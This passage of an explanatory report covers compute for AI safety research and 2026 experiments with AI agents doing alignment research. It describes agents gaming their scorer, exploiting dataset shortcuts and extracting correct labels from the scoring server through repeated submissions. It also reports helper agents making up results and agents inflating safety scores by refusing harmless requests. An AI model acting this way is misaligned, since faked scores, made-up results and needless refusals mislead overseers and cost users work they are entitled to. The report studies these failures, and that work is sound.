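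Outside groups have not supplied the missing figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from whistleblowing policy to technical safety research, but none measures the share of compute given to safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, but doesn't separate safety from other research. With an even split, the same amount of safety compute looks about twice as large if a lab reports it as a share of research compute instead of total compute.

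Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the labs' research outputs as safety, capabilities or other work based on their titles, and estimates how the safety share changes over time. Publication counts may reflect how researchers spend their time, but they indicate little about compute, because a theoretical note and a study that used thousands of chips each count as one publication.

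Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so each percentage point of that spending was almost $100 million. A useful disclosure would separate safety research from monitoring and routine testing before a launch, report compute for experiments and inference separately, and include the number of chips a safety team can use at once.

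### Which research needs a lot of compute

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of one. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, on an H100 GPU doing 400 trillion operations a second.

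| Work | Tokens | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short audit: 1,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens | 20 million | 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model | 100 million | 2 days |
| Long agent test: 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens | 10 billion | 2 months |
| Pretraining from scratch | 10 trillion | 475 years |

The audit and the agent test would actually use several times more compute than the table shows, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, and the auditor and judge models need compute too. The differences between the rows are large enough to remain after accounting for this.

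Experiments on training also need more than one run. To test five changes to the training data, researchers need six versions of the model, including an unchanged one, and perhaps three runs of each to rule out luck. With fine-tuning, those 18 runs take one chip about a month. With pretraining, they take about 8,500 chip-years, which would have used all 20,600 H100-equivalents of the pledge for five months. On 1–2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, they would have taken four to eight years. Researchers therefore try such changes on small models first, and then have to check whether the results hold for large ones.

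Interpretability research can take very little computing power or an enormous amount. Examining a model's internal activity on one prompt takes little more than running the prompt. Cataloguing everything a model represents takes far more. In one common method, researchers record the model's activity over a large sample of text and train a second network to break that activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated that finding all the features would take much more computing power than training the model had.

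Developing mathematical theory, designing test scenarios and analyzing how a model might cause harm require almost no compute for experiments, though a lab that has agents do this work will pay for inference.

### Compute for researchers outside the labs

Universities and nonprofits can get some computing power from public funders. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offers cloud computing as well as grants. Researchers can use this support to audit and fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but they cannot use it to get access to a lab's unreleased models.

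Outsiders depend on the labs for those. Under agreements that OpenAI signed in November, Apollo Research will test whether the company's models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI will supply the compute and the model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training). OpenAI therefore controls how much testing Apollo can do. Apollo has some protection because it will publish its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess, according to thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo runs short of compute, readers may learn of it from the report, whereas the refused flex requests became public only after the Superalignment team had collapsed.

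### Does compute limit safety work at all?

Leike and the sources Kahn cited provide good evidence that a lack of compute limited one team's research, because they knew which experiments they had wanted to run but could not. They also had reasons to be angry with OpenAI, but the company never showed that the team had received the compute it asked for.

A counterargument is that most safety research uses far less compute than a frontier training run. At the end of 2023, 1–2% of OpenAI's compute was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 to 80 for each of the team's 25 people. Few university researchers have close to that many. One person's share would allow hundreds of fine-tuning experiments a month. If experienced supervisors are as scarce as the labs' hiring suggests, many groups will run out of people to design and interpret experiments before they run out of chips.

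People also disagree about what alignment research should consist of. Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need to study frontier models, which would mean their work needs more compute with each generation of models. Others think theory could solve a large part of the problem with hardly any compute. Theory has not yet produced a method that can replace testing models, so for now labs still need experiments.

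Compute therefore severely limits some kinds of safety research and barely limits others. A team's average compute also doesn't show how many chips it can use at once. A thousand chips for ten months provide the same amount of compute as ten thousand for one month, but a researcher who needs the first result to design the next experiment would much rather have the ten thousand. Flex compute was meant to provide such bursts, so refusing it could stop a project even when the team's quarterly budget looked adequate. Agents make these bursts more common because one researcher can now launch more experiments in an afternoon than a small team could once set up in a month.

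## What happened when AI agents were given alignment problems with a score?

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program ran two studies of "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. A computer scored the results. In April, nine agents worked on one research problem for five days. In August, teams of five agents each tried to train one fault, such as deception or flattery, out of a small model. The agents outscored human researchers both times, but neither comparison was on equal terms. Anthropic also makes the models that powered the agents, though it released its code for others to check.

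### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. Researchers use two models to simulate people supervising AI systems far more capable than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisors and labels the training examples, making many mistakes. A larger, stronger model then trains on those labels.

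The strong model might copy the mistakes and end up no better than its teacher. But it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, so even poor labels may be enough to show it what the task is, and it could then do much better than the teacher. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, measures how far this happens:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

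The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, which is a PGR of 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. Both are very small, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They also prepared maths and coding tasks, in which the model had to judge whether a solution was correct.

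### Nine agents and two people

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher assigns with high confidence. The researchers' best result was a PGR of 0.23.

The researchers then started nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated workspace, from which they had removed the correct labels. The agents could train models, post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and send predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent was given a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example, and then decided for itself what to try.

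After five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

Some of the methods the agents found are simple. One trains the student on the half of the teacher's labels with the highest confidence, then on all of them at a slower rate. It scored 0.68, about three times the human result.

Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different types of example. It combines this with the strong student model's first guess to calculate how likely each label is to be correct. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then uses the student's better guesses to correct them again.

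A third method, which scored 0.75, discards half the training examples. It favours keeping those whose labels agree with the labels of examples that the strong model represents similarly internally. Wen and colleagues could follow how the method worked but thought people would have been unlikely to come up with it. They say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have.

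The agents had more time and freedom than the two people. Even at ten hours a day, two people would put in 140 hours in a week, less than a fifth of the agents' 800. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. A fairer test would have given a human team the same hours and the same freedom.

The agents also benefited from being able to submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Someone who submits hundreds of versions and keeps the best will keep some that were merely lucky. Wen and colleagues concede that the unlimited submissions essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods, so it can't give an unbiased final score.

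### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which is kept from the researcher and used to check whether a method works beyond the tests it was tuned on. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to maths and coding. They let themselves adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts.

Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

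The maths result is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement, since luck on the chat task would not have helped with maths. The coding result shows how much a method can depend on the student model's strengths.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was the "unreliable witness" method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, while another method had reached 0.97. They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge. They had asked it only to choose reply A or reply B, without letting it reason first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

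The April experiment produced no evidence that the agents' discoveries work on large models, where Anthropic would need them. But one failed attempt with one method doesn't show that they are useless there.

### Giving the agents different starting points

The nine vague starting points improved the agents' results. Wen and colleagues ran another nine agents without starting points and had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering. These agents soon focused on a few families, especially self-training. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score of just under 0.7, almost triple the human baseline.

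Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. In earlier trial runs, the researchers prescribed a fixed order of work, from proposing ideas to writing code to running the full experiment. Agents with no prescribed order did better because they could run a small test of an uncertain assumption before committing to a full training run. The researchers also tried having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the list was heavily skewed towards a few directions. Wen and colleagues didn't repeat these trials at full scale, so the results are weaker evidence than the comparison of starting points.

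### Scoring well without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped the solutions by the AI model that had written them, since some models had produced more correct solutions than others.

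In the most elaborate trick, agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring server. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could submit a full set of predictions, change one answer, and submit again. Whether the score rose or fell showed which answer was correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks.

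The maths task had a second test set of harder questions from a different competition, but it did not expose the shortcuts either, because a method that exploited patterns in the original data could score well there too. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the chat task for the main experiment, as it was the hardest to cheat on. They concluded that other researchers should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

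### Ten faults and a stricter score

The August experiment included more of these safeguards in its design. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to find training that stops a model from misbehaving without making it less capable, which is closer to what labs do before a launch. They later narrowed the title to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those researchers already understand well enough to test for.

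They chose ten faults and, for each, a small open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed the fault clearly. The table lists five of the faults and how the held-out test for each differed from the tests on which the agents were trying to improve scores.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | What changes in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | The user pushes back over several turns |
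| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | The tricks are of an unfamiliar type |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | The model is working as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for an advantage it doesn't need | The text-adventure games are different |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | The cases fall under the EU's data protection law |

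The other five were deception, hallucination, social bias, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

In each run, four agents first read the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not copy behaviour from a more capable model.

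For every fault there were three to five scored tests. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed on each:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

One hallucination test, for instance, started at 0.577. A method that raised it to about 0.79 would close half the gap.

They then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose method A closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, while method B closes 50% on each. A has the higher ordinary average, 57% to 50%, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%, which is below B's 50%. A method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero overall, so an agent gains little by perfecting a trick that works on only one test.

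Chen and colleagues checked whether using several tests mattered. They scored one team on a single prompt-injection test, where its best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second test and made the model worse by 12% on a third, neither of which the team had tried to improve. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each scored on a different test. All three made progress on their own test but, on average, almost none on the tests they had not seen.

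A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities, which the researchers tested with sets of 200 to 300 questions on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. They rejected a method only if scores fell by clearly more than chance could explain. With so few questions, that meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods passed, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check rules out a collapse in ability, but a method can pass with a 10-point loss, which a product team would probably want to know about before using it.

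### How much the training improved the models

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Each leaderboard's top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test.

The researchers then ran a more open-ended check with Petri, an automated auditing tool of the kind Leike's team uses. The auditor model invented a new scenario for each conversation, which lasted one, three or five turns. The judge model then graded the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length. The same methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

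Petri was a fairer test than the held-out questions, because Chen and colleagues had used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit. But the auditor, the judge and the agents were all Claude models, so all three may overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour.

In a larger version, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on all ten dimensions of a Petri audit at once, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Each agent had eight H100 GPUs, so each run used 96. The dimensions differed somewhat from the original ten faults and included child safety and emotional reliance. Fixing one fault rarely made another much worse. However, the agents kept running into a conflict between safety and helpfulness, because a model that refuses more requests looks safer on every dimension.

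The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed this one. The best accepted version of the smaller model scored 22 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while the highest-scoring rejected version scored 48. Without the rule on refusals, the agents would have more than doubled their score by producing a less useful model.

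### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a training method. Anthropic's team then implemented the proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The ideas covered seven faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it, which could be up to 32 hours of agent work because a team has five agents. Three of the faults were easy to do better on because no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

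The comparison was unfair mainly because the people could not try out their ideas. A researcher normally runs a method, sees it fail, changes a setting and runs it again, but these 28 had to submit a first draft. Scoring by geometric mean especially hurt them, because an idea that did nothing on one of the four tests scored zero overall, and its author could not find out and fix it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

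The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so it is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of two points, the top one would usually score about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias too, and add that researchers at leading labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

Anthropic's summary of the experiment makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. It compares the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed, averaged over several runs, with the 20% that people closed. But the 85% comes from the agents' best methods, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

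Those two proposals were much alike. Both started from the observation that the small model often answered correctly when asked plainly but contradicted that answer under pressure, for example when a user offered a tip for the answer they wanted to hear. Both used the model's plain answers as examples to train it to answer the same way under pressure. The human proposal concentrated on the questions where the model had changed its answer. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told. An agent could find that kind of refinement by testing, which the person could not do.

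### Whether the agents needed human directions

In issue 454 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that setting directions was the only meaningful role people played in the April experiment. The August researchers tested whether agents still needed that help. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea, which they had to carry out faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30, they chose where to begin. The two groups did about equally well.

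Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. In a test on jailbreaks, these teams began with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 attempts. Teams given no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which varied starting points helped a great deal. One explanation is that the August agents all read the same survey and could see a leaderboard, so they had good ideas to copy and a strong reason to copy them. They also ran on a newer model and worked on faults that had already been studied extensively. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors explains the results.

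Chen and colleagues point out that both groups of agents had read the same published research, nearly all of it presumably by people, so the result also doesn't mean that human ideas were unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one known technique, in which the model trains on its own answers from cases where it did not flatter the user. The agents were good at improving published ideas and did not need a person to pick one for them. Neither experiment tested whether they could manage in an area with few published ideas.

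### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In both experiments so far, a powerful model improved much smaller ones. A lab that wants each generation of AI to align the next needs a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does before a release.

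Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, a restriction meant to keep the trial quick. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used roughly 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of ten faults. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

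The result is striking but has three weaknesses. The 65% comes from the same audit that guided the search, so Sonnet 5 may partly have found data that suits the audit. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model must go through, which can bring misbehaviour back. Finally, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while people supervising a system far more capable than they are would face a much wider gap.

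Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The paper compares the 2,400 examples with two published training recipes, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons, or roughly 125 and 580 times as many. All these ratios are based on the number of examples, not on what the training achieved. Anthropic's normal procedure must also cover many problems outside the ten in the audit, such as political bias, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already benefited from part of that procedure.

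### Can many attempts replace good judgement?

In January, Leike had suggested letting models try many ideas to make up for poor "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic takes the April results as a sign that this could work. Wen and colleagues doubt that taste is needed just to find methods that score well, and think trying a variety of ideas may be enough.

When each attempt takes few resources, AI agents can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A skilled researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time, but who can try only one, is therefore less likely to succeed than an agent whose ideas work 2% of the time but which can try 150. The agent has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

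The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the score reliably identifies the successes. The agents' attempts were far from independent, as their crowding into a few families shows. In one August trial on sycophancy, the researchers let agents use any training data but only one basic kind of training, in which the model imitates example answers. Those agents proposed more methods than any other team in the comparison but did worst, closing 4.5% of the gap, while agents with no restriction closed 26%. The additional attempts did not make up for excluding the kinds of training that worked.

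Scoring errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. Of the 150 attempts in the example, about three would be real successes. If 1% of the failures were also scored as successes, that would add one or two more, so about a third of the apparent successes would be false. The April agents searched for such errors, so the true error rate is higher than chance alone would suggest. In August, an AI monitor flagged 2.4% of attempts as cheating, though none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

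Chen and colleagues also measured how much searching for the top score helped. For two faults, they took methods from different places on the leaderboard and audited each with Petri. A lower Petri grade means safer behaviour.

| Method | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| A tenth of the way up | 5.6 | 7.0 |
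| Around the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Winner | 2.1 | 5.7 |

A mid-ranked method brought nearly all the improvement that the best one did. For deception, the best method was no safer than the mid-ranked one, within measurement error. If this holds more widely, a lab could stop searching much earlier and lose little improvement, since five methods picked at random would have a 97% chance of including at least one from the top half. However, the agents learned from one another, so a mid-ranked method may have benefited from dozens of earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues also caution that four methods per fault are too few to tell whether the benefit levels off or keeps growing slowly.

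Making many attempts can therefore replace some skill in choosing which ones to make, but only where each attempt takes little time and computing power and the score is hard to game. The August agents could make 150 attempts because each took half an hour of training on one GPU. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and to need many long runs to observe. If each attempt took a week, five agents with one GPU each would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. A researcher who could rule out the worst hundred in advance would save 20 of those weeks.

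## Which parts of the research still need people?

In the April and August experiments, a program scored how well each attempt had worked and reported the score to the agents. Much of alignment research has no such program. In the blackmail project, people decided what to study, what would count as misbehaviour and whether to trust a low score. If an agent made one of these decisions badly, its score would not fall.

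### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform without a score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

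Ordinary conference review would have been a weaker test. In two experiments, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

The question closest to alignment, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits, and whether changing the model's parameters can then control each trait separately. Personality matters for safety partly because it affects how readily a model exploits loopholes during training. For the other question, from the University of Toronto, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made a model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

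Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model tools and lets it work for days. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance of GPU time and access to the web. It could start helper agents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. The people running the study intervened three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

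The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, an agent found the cause and fixed them. Before the study, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 ("reject") and the alarm paper a 1 ("strong reject"), and both reviewers were confident.

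### Why the authors rejected the papers

The agent working on personality measured a trait such as formality mainly by counting how many of a model's words appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". He also objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand instead of using an established set from psychology.

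The alarm agent misinterpreted its results. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful warning, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent recommended an alarm based on the model's outputs instead, but Nguyen found that this largely repeated published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

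Both agents started with reasonable ideas. The two reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions too quickly. The personality agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore several methods but settled on one after five hours. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 100-plus hours.

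In fifteen rounds of reviewing the agents' papers, the AI referee never recommended accepting one, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. However, it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally serious. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

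Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments or misrepresented data to make a paper look better. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The personality agent abandoned its main claim after a fair comparison with a rival method. The April agents, which were trying to raise a score, had repeatedly cheated. The agents in this study had no score, so they had less to gain from cheating, but they also had no clear way to tell when their work was good enough.

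### How much two papers can prove

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and are co-authors of the evaluation. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and it published the full reviews so that others could judge whether the criticism was fair. Some of the faults don't depend on opinion. For instance, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

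The setup may also have held the agents back. The bug in OpenClaw forced the personality agent to restart its session five times and the alarm agent 14 times, and each restart lost some of what the agent was tracking. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time.

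To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers repeated the alarm project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent did better in one respect, finding and using a dataset with real changes. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. The researchers judged that it, too, made no new contribution.

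More capable models may do better. Claude Opus 4.8 produced worse papers in earlier trials without extended reasoning, so the results depend on the quality of the model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 next. They disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into an early view. They agree that more time alone would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

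The authors supplied both questions, so the study did not test whether agents can choose a good one. The agents failed at the steps that follow, even with a question that experts already considered worth asking.

### What the labs report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A person therefore still has to turn a vague problem into a well-defined task.

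The intern also needs help during tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure does not distinguish a one-line correction from a new plan. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the figure covers the tasks whose success was easiest to judge, where agents should need the least help.

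OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Between January and August, the agents produced more text in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Technical support has shifted to agents much more than these decisions have. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

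Anthropic published its own figures the same month. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs. One is the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. The table combines the definitions and shares that Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

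| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, and less than "collaborates" at AL1 and AL2 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Between 64% and 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole task | None |

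In February, the share at AL4 had been under 1%. The step from AL4 to AL5 is large. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would identify a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Below AL5, then, Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. A model might give too much credit to work done by another copy of itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February, which is too steep to be only a rating error. Part of the rise could still be an artefact if employees began to describe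 Claude's share of their work in more detail.

Both companies' figures cover AI research in general, of which alignment is a small part. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part of that research. Safety work may therefore use agents at least as heavily as other research does. But if the rated tasks are split among subjects roughly as the computing power is, the index could rise a lot without any change in how people do alignment research.

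METR, an outside group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR found that people remained in control of the research and that AI helped mostly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

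That fits an index on which much of the work is at AL4 and none is at AL5. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them are weak evidence. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

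### Can cheap trials replace research taste?

Researchers disagree about how long people will need to supply research taste. Leike expects many cheap trials to make up for a lack of it, as do Wen and colleagues. The August agents did not need starting ideas from people.

Models may also be acquiring some taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with those people had made. According to a summary by gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

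Kirgis and colleagues take the opposite view of open-ended work. They argue that an agent can improve a method by watching a score, but it can't use a score to decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to give up and start over. Their own agents often responded sensibly to the latest criticism by adding a robustness check or narrowing a claim, but after dozens of such choices they still ended up with papers that nobody wanted. A model could therefore win most comparisons of single steps and still fail to detect that the whole project had reached a dead end.

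METR's findings give the optimists limited support. If agents' lack of taste were holding AI research back badly, progress at Anthropic should have slowed as agents took over more of the work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it saw no significant bottleneck. But the estimate concerns how well models do "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Research that aims to improve performance on such tasks comes with a score, so trial and error should work best there. thezvi also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

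A simple calculation shows why measurement matters so much. Suppose agents produce 128 research proposals, and a judge compares them in pairs in a knockout competition. The best proposal has to win seven rounds, so if the judge picks the better of two proposals with probability *q*, the best one wins the competition with probability *q*^7.

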